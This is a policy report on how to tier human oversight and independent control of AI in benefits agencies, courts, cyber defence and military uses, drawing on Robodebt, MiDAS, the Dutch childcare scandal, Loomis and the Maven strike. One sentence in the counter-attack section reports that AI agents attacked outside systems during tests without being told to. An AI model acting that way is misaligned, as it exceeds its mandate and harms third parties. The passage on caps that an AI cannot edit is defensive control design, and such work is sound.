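An automatic limit does not depend on anyone paying attention. Suppose the system normally refuses about 4,000 claims a week, and the agency limits automatic refusals to 5,000. If a faulty update pushed refusals up to 12,000, the last 7,000 would wait for a person. Sampling would be slow to reveal this, because 5,000 checks a year is fewer than 100 a week. The limit would not help if the AI began refusing the wrong people at the usual rate, but sampling would eventually reveal that problem.

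Agencies can combine these methods and reserve careful approval for the decisions that do the most harm when they are wrong. If a fifth of the million claims end in refusal, spending ten minutes on each refusal takes about 21 reviewers, instead of the 104 needed to review every claim. Two more people could check a sample of all decisions, including approvals. For the assistant that maintains payments software, careful approval of each change is practical because there are far fewer changes than individual actions, and a programmer can spend an hour on one if necessary.

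## How should AI in benefits and courts be tiered?

A benefits agency can reserve its caseworkers' time for refusals only if it knows which of its tools lead to them. Some tools have that effect indirectly, since flagging a claim for checking can stop a family's money as effectively as refusing it. Courts have a similar problem with tools that summarise evidence or score defendants. They also need protection from the government, which often runs their computer systems.

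### Where the rules place each benefits task

| Task | United States (federal agencies) | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answering the public's general questions** | Normally not high-impact | Normally not high-risk | Normally outside the directive |
| **Flagging possible fraud** | Presumed high-impact | High-risk | Covered; the score sets the level |
| **Recommending a decision** | Presumed high-impact if it is a principal basis | High-risk | Covered; the score sets the level |
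| **Granting or refusing a claim** | Presumed high-impact | High-risk | Covered; a person must decide at Levels III and IV |

The table's first row has exceptions. OMB also lists people's "ability to apply" for critical services, so a chatbot could be high-impact if people had to use it to submit a claim. Even an ordinary chatbot can do harm by wrongly telling someone that they do not qualify, because that person may never apply and so have no refusal to appeal.

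In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats fraud flags as high-risk even when a caseworker decides whether there was fraud, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. It also treats a chatbot that answers caseworkers' legal questions about a particular applicant's claim as high-risk, but exempts one that looks up the applicant's age for them.

A tool that summarises medical reports is also exempt, provided the caseworker reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Caseworkers may skip that review even if a manual requires it, because a summary saves time mainly by sparing them the reading. Unless its records show that caseworkers open the reports, the agency should treat the summary as a recommendation. The Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company.

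### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services developed Robodebt to recover benefits overpaid from the 2010–11 financial year onward, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The software compared people's annual income in tax records with the income they had reported while on benefits. It then spread the annual figure evenly over the year. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, quotes a critic who says this left recipients to prove whether a debt existed.

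Suppose a student earns A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then claims benefits for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. The annual income is A$20,800, which averages A$800 over 26 fortnights. If each dollar above A$150 a fortnight reduces the benefit by 50 cents (a simplified rule), the software would calculate a debt of:

13 × 0.5 × (800 − 150) = A$4,225

The student owes nothing. An expert who studied income averaging for the official robodebt inquiry writes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method was unlikely to be accurate for students and others without standard full-time hours.

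Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The commission concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

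The government cancelled the debts in 2020, but people are still waiting for compensation. SBS reports that on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share. Those who asked for an individual assessment will start to receive their money in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

### MiDAS

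Michigan's unemployment agency used a similar method in MiDAS, a system that decided fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. According to the court in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst.*, MiDAS spread a claimant's wages evenly over each quarter, even if they had truthfully reported weeks without income.

The agency also let the software decide whether people had cheated. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, it recorded intentional fraud. It also recorded intentional fraud for some multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant wrote that the mistake was unintentional. The software then issued penalties, intercepted tax refunds and started deductions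 from wages.

One plaintiff had stopped claiming benefits in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she did not reply. A year later it found that she had committed fraud, and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. She admitted that she had neglected to read the agency's messages, but someone who no longer claims benefits has little reason to check for them.

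Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early review of some of the 53,633 fraud cases MiDAS had flagged found 93% were wrong. In the completed review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator had also been involved, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency expected to refund more than $20.8 million.

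Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. In most of these cases, the agency said, they had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Partway through the review of cases with some staff involvement, the agency attributed 72% of reversals to averaging (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)).

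The lower reversal rate suggests that investigators helped, though they may have received different kinds of cases. They still left thousands of false findings in place. Caseworkers cannot correct the software's rule if they have to apply it, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that staff deciding fraud cases could use the same "logic trees" as the software, in which silence meant fraud.

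Appeals did not make up for this. Claimants appealed only 4,955 of the 67,739 findings, or about 7%. The agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that were not appealed. Many people learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk that they were inaccurate. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that people without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. Officials investigated the applications with high scores but could not see what had produced the scores.

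The authority suspended payments as soon as the model selected a family, before anyone had found a mistake. Parents who asked what was wrong often got no answer. The authority could reclaim every payment, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature. Officials assumed that parents labelled as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000 had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in instalments. Some families lost their homes. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to keep reclaiming payments.

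The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The data protection authority had found that in May 2018 the tax authority still held records of dual nationality for over 1.4 million people, which it should have removed in 2014 (NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020)). The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

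Amnesty International blames the model for only part of the harm. A fairer model would have selected fewer foreign parents, but those it selected could still have been ruined over a missing signature.

### Which of the three OMB's rules would have reached

If US federal agencies had run these three systems, OMB's M-25-21 memo would have covered only the Dutch model, because it excludes software that only follows human-written rules. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and MiDAS followed rules that the agency had written. The federal judge called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS was actually a state system, so the memo would not have applied to it in any case.

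Under the memo, the Dutch model would have been presumed high-impact, so the agency would have had to test it and assess its effect on civil rights. That might well have exposed the model's use of nationality. The memo would not have covered the €3,000 threshold, because that was a fixed rule.

The EU AI Act leaves a similar gap because its recitals exclude systems based solely on human-written rules, though the GDPR still restricts fully automated decisions. Canada's directive would cover all three systems, but it would not guarantee that a person made the final decision, because a debt-recovery system might score only Level II, which does not require this.

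For benefits, Canada's boundary is better than OMB's exclusion. Canada covers software only if it helps to make administrative decisions about people, so it avoids including every tax calculator, as a memo that covered all software would. An argument for OMB's exclusion is that officials can read a written rule and courts can strike it down, but people could also read Australia's averaging rule, and it lasted for years. Agencies that used Canada's boundary would have had to test averaging on a few hundred people whose fortnightly earnings they already knew, which would probably have revealed the fault within days.

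### Why granting and refusing may deserve different tiers

Reviewing benefit refusals and grants equally can do more harm than good. A wrongful refusal can immediately leave someone without money for food or rent. A wrongful grant costs public money, but the agency can usually stop it later.

Suppose an AI grants 600,000 claims, 1% of them wrongly. Caseworkers review every grant and catch half of the mistakes, but they also overturn 2% of the correct grants. They prevent 3,000 wrongful payments and refuse 11,880 people who were entitled to the money. If each wrongful payment would have cost €2,000, the agency saves €6 million before paying the caseworkers. It would do better to let the AI grant clear claims, check a sample of them, and send everything else to a caseworker.

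The European Commission classifies granting benefits as high-risk too, because a mistaken grant can lead the authority to reclaim the money later. Robodebt, which was designed to recover past payments, shows how serious this risk is. Granting therefore belongs in a lower tier only if the agency bears the cost of its own mistakes instead of reclaiming money from people who gave truthful information.

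Wrongful grants can also become expensive. The Dutch government compensated 44,000 people for the childcare benefits scandal, and at least 20,000 of them were not victims, according to sources cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 or more each, that would be at least €600 million. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said it could not give a well-founded figure without reassessing every file. People, not AI, made these grants, and senior officials reportedly ignored internal warnings. An agency that grants claims automatically should cap the total it pays this way each week, so that organised fraudsters cannot exploit a weakness for months.

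Automatic grants have another drawback. If caseworkers see only the claims that the AI did not grant, each one looks suspicious to them, much like a flagged claim in the Netherlands. Those claimants also wait longer. The agency should not tell caseworkers why a claim reached them until they have formed a view, and it should compare waiting times between groups.

### When payments stop

An outage in a benefits system can harm people whose claims nobody doubts. After one late payment, a household without savings may miss its rent and then face bank charges or an eviction notice that a later payment does not cancel. A three-day outage could do far more harm on the day before rent is due than in the middle of the month.

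The damage from an outage depends heavily on what happens when the AI produces no result. If the agency pays existing recipients only after an AI confirms that they still qualify, an outage stops everyone's payments. But if payments continue unless a caseworker decides otherwise, an outage only delays the eligibility checks.

The agency can also keep last month's payment list somewhere that does not depend on the AI provider. If 500,000 people receive a benefit and 3% have a change of circumstances each month, repeating the previous payments would give 485,000 people the right amount. Staff could correct the rest later. New applicants have no previous payment to repeat, so the agency should use its limited manual capacity for them and make emergency advances where it can.

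### A placement for benefits

A chatbot that gives general information needs only regular checks of its answers, with a second provider or a telephone line as backup. Recommendations and refusals belong in a high tier for oversight. A caseworker should examine the evidence before any refusal, reduction or penalty takes effect, and should be free to depart from the software's rule. Software can grant clear claims automatically under the conditions above.

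The tier of a fraud flag should depend on what the flag triggers. A flag that lists a claim for checking while payments continue needs sampling and a test for bias. A flag that suspends payment has the same effect as a refusal, so it needs the same approval from a caseworker. An unanswered letter should never count as proof of fraud.

Agencies need moderate to high independent control over the tools that affect payments. They should be able to keep payments going without the provider, and to refuse a new model version until they have tested it on their own claims. They have less need to own the servers, as long as the payment list and case files remain available elsewhere. Claimants' medical records may justify more protection.

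The use of learned models in fraud detection is still disputed. Amnesty International wants governments to ban black-box systems there, along with models that keep learning while in use if their decisions have legal effects. The EU permits both with safeguards. A ban on models that keep learning is easy to defend, because test results are weak evidence about a system that has since changed. Banning every black box would rule out nearly all large language models. Agencies could instead require each flag to identify a specific discrepancy that the claimant can see and answer.

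### Court tasks under the EU rules

The EU AI Act's entry on the administration of justice covers AI that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. It also covers similar tools in arbitration and other out-of-court procedures whose outcomes have legal effects. The European Commission gives examples in its draft guidelines:

| Task | Draft classification |
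|---|---|
| **Transcribing a hearing** | Not high-risk |
| **Assigning cases by workload or specialism** | Not high-risk |
| **Searching case law by keyword** | Not high-risk |
| **Choosing precedents by analysing the facts of a case** | High-risk |
| **Recommending whether a case is admissible** | High-risk |
| **Drafting a ruling, even on a small claim** | High-risk |
| **Polishing a ruling the judge has written** | Exempt |

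The Commission accepts that transcription errors may affect people's rights, but keeps transcription out of the high-risk category because the tool does not analyse anything. This is a reasonable reading of the Act, but it is a poor guide to how much harm an error can do. If the software drops "not" from a witness's answer, an appeal court that works from the transcript may never know. A court can deal with this with little effort by keeping the recording and letting both sides correct the text.

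The boundary around research is harder to apply. The Commission places a tool that builds a timeline from the evidence outside the category because, in its view, the tool organises material without evaluating it. But leaving a telephone call out of the timeline in effect evaluates the call as unimportant, and a judge with thousands of pages to read is unlikely to notice the omission.

### Risk scores and *State v. Loomis*

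A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. In the EU, a score prepared for a judge would probably be classed as high-risk, and it could not be exempted because it profiles a person. The European Commission says a court-appointed expert may be acting on the court's behalf, so a court could not avoid the rules by having a psychologist run the software.

In the United States, the tier depends on who runs the tool. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions about bail, sentencing or parole, but its memo binds only federal executive agencies. The memo could therefore cover a score from the Bureau of Prisons, but would not cover one from a federal probation officer, who works for the judiciary. Nor does it bind state courts and state prison services, which handle most American criminal cases. Canada's directive covers administrative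 decisions, which do not include court judgments.

The best-known American ruling on such scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a state corrections department report that included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool. The developer kept the formula secret, so Loomis could not examine how it had weighed his answers.

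The court allowed judges to consider the scores but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings, including that the scores are based on data about groups and that some studies had raised concerns about how they treat minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The warning about groups matters because a judge who sees only the label "high risk" could easily assume that most defendants given that label would reoffend, even when most would not. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend, and a tool labels 70% of those 200 "high risk", but also 30% of the other 800. The label then covers 140 people who would reoffend and 240 who would not, so only 37% of those labelled "high risk" would reoffend.

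*Loomis* predates today's AI models, but courts still face the question of whether a judge can properly weigh a score that nobody in the courtroom can examine. Experiments on reviewers give little reason to rely on written warnings. Giving the defence access to the tool would help more, because the defence could then show how the score changes when one answer is corrected.

### Guidance for judges

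Recent guidance from the courts mostly concerns chatbots. The judiciary of England and Wales, which updated its guidance in October 2025, accepts AI for summarising text and for administrative work if judges check the results, but advises against using it for legal analysis or for research they cannot verify independently. This is stricter than the Commission's 2026 draft, which would exempt a case-law database with AI summaries and plain-language search. The two documents have different purposes, since the Commission decides which products carry legal duties and the judiciary advises judges on how to work.

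The US federal judiciary issued interim guidance in July 2025 that cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. That October, two federal judges told a senator that their staff had used ChatGPT and Perplexity while drafting orders that contained serious errors. Both judges had withdrawn the orders. Neither had deliberately handed a decision to AI, which suggests that courts need rules for clerks and interns as well as judges.

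### Why control by "the government" is not enough

A foreign ministry has independent control of its AI if the state runs it, but a court needs more than that because the state is often a party to its cases. The state prosecutes defendants, collects taxes, refuses asylum and defends benefit decisions. If the justice ministry ran the model that a judge used to draft rulings, its staff might be able to read a draft before the other side heard the result. They could also change the model's instructions so that its summaries of asylum appeals gave more weight to the government's evidence.

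The arrangement would be a problem even if the ministry never did any of this. The European Commission cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that German public prosecutors could not count as a judicial authority for issuing European arrest warrants because they were exposed to the risk of influence by the executive. The court ruled this way even though no minister had given an instruction in the cases at issue. The same reasoning fits a ministry that has the power to alter a court's AI.

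Even administrative software can raise this concern. In 2018, Poland's Ministry of Justice introduced software that allocates cases to judges at random, and a foundation went to court to find out how it worked. Anyone who can influence the allocation can try to steer a sensitive case to a friendly judge. The Commission is right that such a tool does not interpret the law, but the tool should not be put in a low tier for independent control just because it is in a low tier for human oversight.

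The EU's proposed assurance levels measure protection from foreign control, so a cloud service run by a country's own justice ministry could reach the highest level even if it gave the executive control over the courts' AI. Courts therefore need to ensure that their own executive cannot read, change or stop their AI. They also need protection from foreign orders, as the International Criminal Court discovered, and from the provider, which may be a party to a case.

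A tribunal hearing benefits appeals should also not use the same model as the benefits agency. Otherwise, a flaw that led to a wrongful refusal could recur in the summary the tribunal reads, and the appeal would seem to confirm the refusal independently.

### A placement for courts

| Task | Human oversight | Control by the courts |
|---|---|---|
| **Transcription** | Keep the recording; let the parties correct the text | Moderate, and high for closed hearings |
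| **Keyword search** | The judge reads the cited judgment | Low, if nobody can link searches to a case |
| **Choosing precedents and summarising evidence** | The judge checks the file; the parties can see the output | High |
| **Risk scores** | The judge gives reasons beyond the score; the defence can test the tool | High |
| **Drafting rulings** | The judge decides before seeing any draft | Very high |

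When AI drafts rulings, whether the judge decides the case before reading the draft matters more than whether the judge signs it at the end, because a judge who starts from a persuasive draft may never consider the alternative. Deciding first also lets the judge notice when the draft argues for a different outcome. The AI system's availability matters less in courts than in benefits because judges can write their own rulings, but urgent applications still need a clerk who can read them the same day.

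The tiering of small, undisputed debts is the most contested. Germany already issues payment orders by machine and lets the debtor object, which spares judges much routine work, but the Commission would classify AI that drafts such orders as high-risk. An automatic order is acceptable if an objection immediately brings in a judge. However, the MiDAS figures show that people who don't respond don't necessarily agree, so the court should at least confirm that the debtor received the order before anyone enforces it.

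People also disagree about who should run the servers for the courts' AI. A justice ministry usually has more engineers and better security than a single court, and a small court that ran its own servers might protect its drafts from the minister but lose them to hackers. A shared computing centre under a judicial council, with its own staff and a protected budget, would address both risks. Where a country cannot afford one, its courts could leave transcription and search on the ministry's systems and keep AI out of drafting.

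## How should AI in cyber defence and the military be tiered?

An air-defence crew with a missile seconds away cannot take over the machine's work by hand, whereas a judge can write a ruling without AI. Security staff facing fast-spreading malware have much the same problem as the crew. The main AI rules offer little guidance to either group. OMB's M-25-21 memo excludes national security systems, and the EU AI Act excludes purely military and national security uses.

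The gap in US rules is slightly narrower than it looks, because US law counts weapons, intelligence work and the command of forces as national security systems, but generally not routine payroll, personnel or logistics software. A Pentagon tool that screens applicants for civilian jobs could therefore be high-impact AI under M-25-21. For most systems that do fall in the gap, the United States relied until recently on a directive about weapons and a framework for other national security uses.

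### Directive 3000.09 on weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." It has lighter rules for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the example of homing munitions that lock on after launch.

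Designers of both types must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A ship's captain could meet this standard by deciding when to switch on the missile defences, and against what, without anyone approving each shot. The standard can fit very different weapons, but it is hard to enforce because the department does not define what level is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of such weapons.

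Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they check that it can complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask an operator. The following do not need these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and aim only at objects such as missiles;
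- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed craft in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for an urgent military need.

A crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, which is a good reason not to require approval of each shot. But the senior review takes place long before anyone fires the weapon, so time pressure is not a good reason to skip it. Such defences can also kill people by mistake, although the department could argue that armed forces have used them for decades and that they do not target people. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the jet as an incoming missile. The battery's human crew had very little time to question the classification.

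The directive also excludes cyber weapons and any system that is not a weapon, so it probably does not cover software that recommends targets to an officer.

### The 2024 national security framework

The Biden administration covered many of these other uses in October 2024 with its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It prohibited agencies from using AI to:

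- remove people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons;
- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights;
- make the final decision on someone's asylum status;
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike, unless the agency had rigorously tested the AI and trained staff oversaw the estimate;
- issue intelligence reports based only on AI output without a clear warning to readers.

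A high-impact tier sat below the prohibitions. An agency had to presume that AI was high-impact if it "controls or significantly influences" certain activities. These included labelling someone a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty, producing finished intelligence by AI alone, and using malicious software that let AI rewrite its code in risky ways without human oversight. "Significantly influences" was broader than OMB's "principal basis" test, so an agency could not easily avoid the tier by pointing out that an analyst had also read other evidence.

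Agencies had to test high-impact AI in realistic conditions, train staff not to over-rely on it, and give operators a way to report unsafe uses. They could use the AI only if its benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. Intelligence agencies had to follow these rules, although they are exempt from the high-impact rules in M-25-21.

### What is still in force

President Trump changed both arrangements on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He rescinded the Biden memorandum on which the framework was based, along with its "associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it.

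| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09** | 2023 version probably still in force | An update, due on 3 September 2026 |
| **2024 framework** | Rescinded on 5 June 2026 | A policy on AI in national security systems, due on 3 September 2026 |

Neither replacement seems to be public. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the directive's most recent update. Trump ordered a revision of the directive without cancelling the existing text, but he did cancel the framework. Since June, officials have therefore had no public list of prohibited and high-impact uses for these systems, unless their own agency keeps one. The new policy is meant to match M-25-21 as far as appropriate, which could restore a high-impact tier.

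NSPM-11 requires AI to be lawful, tested and controllable, so the privacy group EPIC is a little harsh when it accuses the administration, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. But those duties apply equally to every use, so officials cannot use them to decide whether a list of targets needs closer oversight than an order for spare parts.

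Some senators want firmer rules. Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid update of the directive could endanger American and allied troops, particularly if it shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would write requirements for reviewing and verifying such weapons into law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved provisions on the subject.

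### Maven and the Minab school strike

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers find targets. The Pentagon made it a formal programme of record in March 2026, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, a day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

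Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

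These accounts do not necessarily conflict. If an old record described the school as a military building, the software could have worked as designed and still put it on a list. An officer could then have made the final decision using the same old record. So neither Palantir's denial nor Amodei's assurance settles whether the oversight was adequate.

The pace does not settle it either. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once, and planners may have checked some targets months earlier. If every target had needed a fresh half-hour check, the work would have taken 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. A large military could find that many people, though not all of them would have the right skills. A shortage of time is therefore a weak excuse for not checking a fixed target such as a building.

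Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude, which helps explain Amodei's uncertainty. Investigators have to rely on the military's own records. For any use that recommends targets, the tier should require a record of what the AI recommended, how old its information was, who approved the strike, and what warnings they had seen.

Existing rules cover Maven poorly. The weapons directive excludes systems that are not weapons. The 2024 framework was still formally in force when the war began, but its rule on casualty estimates did not clearly cover the choice of targets. CSIS wants the directive to treat software as a weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions instead.

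Even CSIS's definition would exclude Maven as long as an officer approves each strike. A rule for target recommendations needs a different test, based on how much the AI influences the decision. The framework's phrase "significantly influences" would be a good starting point for that test.

### Four military tasks

Logistics is usually the least dangerous military use of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists predictive maintenance, planning support and matching people's skills to jobs among the military's current uses. Wrongly predicting that a truck needs new brakes wastes a part, but missing a crack in a helicopter's rotor may kill the crew, so mechanics should keep doing regular inspections whatever the AI predicts. Independent control matters more than the routine work suggests, because an enemy who obtained the maintenance records could learn which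 ships cannot sail.

In intelligence analysis, small wording changes can do harm. A summary that changes "may be a weapons store" to "is a weapons store" removes the doubt that might have led someone to check again. Analysts should be able to open the source behind each claim, and the claim should keep its date and degree of doubt when it passes to another office. The need for independent control is very high because the files may reveal informants and surveillance methods.

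Software that recommends targets belongs in the top tier for oversight, even though it doesn't fire weapons. The EU requires two people to verify a biometric match, and a military could apply the same rule to targets. One of the two should examine the evidence before seeing the AI's recommendation. The software could also refuse to list any building whose use nobody had confirmed within, for instance, the past 30 days, which would keep outdated records from producing targets however tired the officers were.

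Weapon release needs different oversight for different targets. A person should approve an attack on people, or on a building where people may be. For defence against incoming missiles, the commander can set the area, period and permitted target types in advance, while an operator watches and can stop the system. A drone that loses its radio link falls between these cases. It could continue towards a target that an operator had already selected, but it should turn back if it can no longer identify that target.

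### Why prior approval can fail in cyber defence

In 2017 the malware NotPetya brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018). An analyst who needed five minutes to approve a response would have been too late to save the network. Even slower malware can spread faster than people can respond. If the number of infected machines doubles every minute, a single infected laptop leads to 1,024 infected machines in ten minutes.

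In its note on automated safety mechanisms, OMB still requires agencies to decide what oversight and accountability are appropriate when there is no time for approval. Systems that must act quickly therefore still need oversight, but people have to do most of their thinking before the attack.

Civilian cyber defence often falls outside the strict tiers. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for attack or active defence that could seriously injure people. Sorting alerts on an office network would not normally qualify. According to the EU AI Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. An agency may therefore have to set its own limits for a tool that can disconnect thousands of machines.

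### Sorting alerts and isolating machines

Suppose a government's security centre receives 50,000 alerts a day. Reading them all at two minutes each would take more than 200 analysts working eight-hour shifts. AI has to do most of the sorting, and the main danger is that it closes an alert about a real attack. Staff who checked 500 random alerts a day would have only about a 1% chance of finding any particular mistake. They would learn more by staging harmless attacks and counting how many the AI reports.

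Isolating a machine means cutting it off from the network. It can stop an infection within seconds, and staff can reconnect the machine if the alarm was false. Whether AI should do this without approval depends on the chance that the attack is real, *p*, the harm from isolating a healthy machine, *F*, and the extra harm from waiting for approval during a real attack, *D*. Acting at once is better when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives:

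*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*)

The table uses invented harm scores.

| Machine | Harm of a false alarm (*F*) | Extra harm of waiting (*D*) | Act without approval when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 2 | 2,000 | 0.1% |
| Server that routes emergency calls | 3,000 | 2,000 | 60% |

The AI could isolate the laptop on weak evidence, but it should have fairly strong evidence before it interrupts emergency calls. A good fallback, such as a second server already running elsewhere, would lower *F* and make faster action safer. The calculation assumes that the AI estimates *p* accurately, which the agency has to test.

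An attacker could also fake signs of infection to trick the AI into shutting down the network. A cap on how many machines the AI can isolate, such as 50 an hour, would limit the damage, and a fixed rule could prevent it from isolating both a server and its backup. The cap would slow the AI's response to a large real attack, so somebody on duty must have the authority to raise it. A separate system that the AI cannot edit should enforce these limits.

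### Patching and counter-attack

A patch is a change to software that closes a security hole. Delaying a patch gives attackers more time to use the hole, but a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it in less than an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. An AI that installed its own patches everywhere at once could cause a similar failure, though AI did not cause this one.

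An agency can let AI write and test patches, then install them on 1% of its machines first. If those machines keep working for an hour, the installation can continue automatically. A programmer should approve patches for payment systems and other services that would be hard to restore.

Counter-attack is different because it harms machines outside the agency. Attackers often work through computers they have hijacked, so a counter-attack may disable a hospital's server and leave the attacker unharmed. The hospital cannot get the damage reversed by phoning the agency, and if the hospital is abroad, its government may regard the counter-attack as a hostile act. AI agents have also attacked outsiders during tests without being told to. Blocking the attacker's traffic at the agency's own border achieves much of the benefit with far less risk. Every counter-attack should therefore require a person's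 approval, and most civilian agencies should not give AI the tools for one.

Very few public rules now cover military cyber attacks. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, and the framework no longer includes its entry on self-rewriting malware. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* governs the cybersecurity of national security systems, which mainly means protecting them.

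### Guidance on AI agents and industrial control systems

Industrial control systems run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and railway signals. Isolating a pump's controller may flood a plant or leave its operators unable to see the water level, whereas isolating an infected laptop stops someone's email. Engineers also cannot restart a turbine every time a patch arrives.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, and warn against relying on large language models to make them. They also advise keeping a way to run the plant without AI, and prefer designs that send data out of the control network to designs that give AI access to that network.

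Fast protection does not always need AI. Power grids have long used protective relays, simple devices that cut a circuit within a fraction of a second when the current is dangerous. A utility can keep relays for emergencies and use AI to look for early signs of trouble, which an engineer has time to check.

The allied agencies' 2026 guide, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, recommends starting AI agents on low-risk tasks with narrow access, and puts containment and the ability to reverse an action ahead of efficiency. This approach suits alert sorting and laptop isolation well. Both documents are only advice, so an agency still has to write the limits into its own tiers.

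### The case for faster machine action, and the case against

CSIS makes a strong practical case for giving military machines more freedom. Most drones depend on a radio link, so an enemy can make them useless by jamming it. A single attack drone may also need a team of three to six people, which is hard to sustain when drones carry out about 80% of strike missions in Ukraine. CSIS warns that Russia is learning from every engagement while the United States deliberates. But its evidence on this is uneven. It says both that nobody has fielded a completely autonomous drone and that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems".

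Hegseth goes further. In January he argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027.

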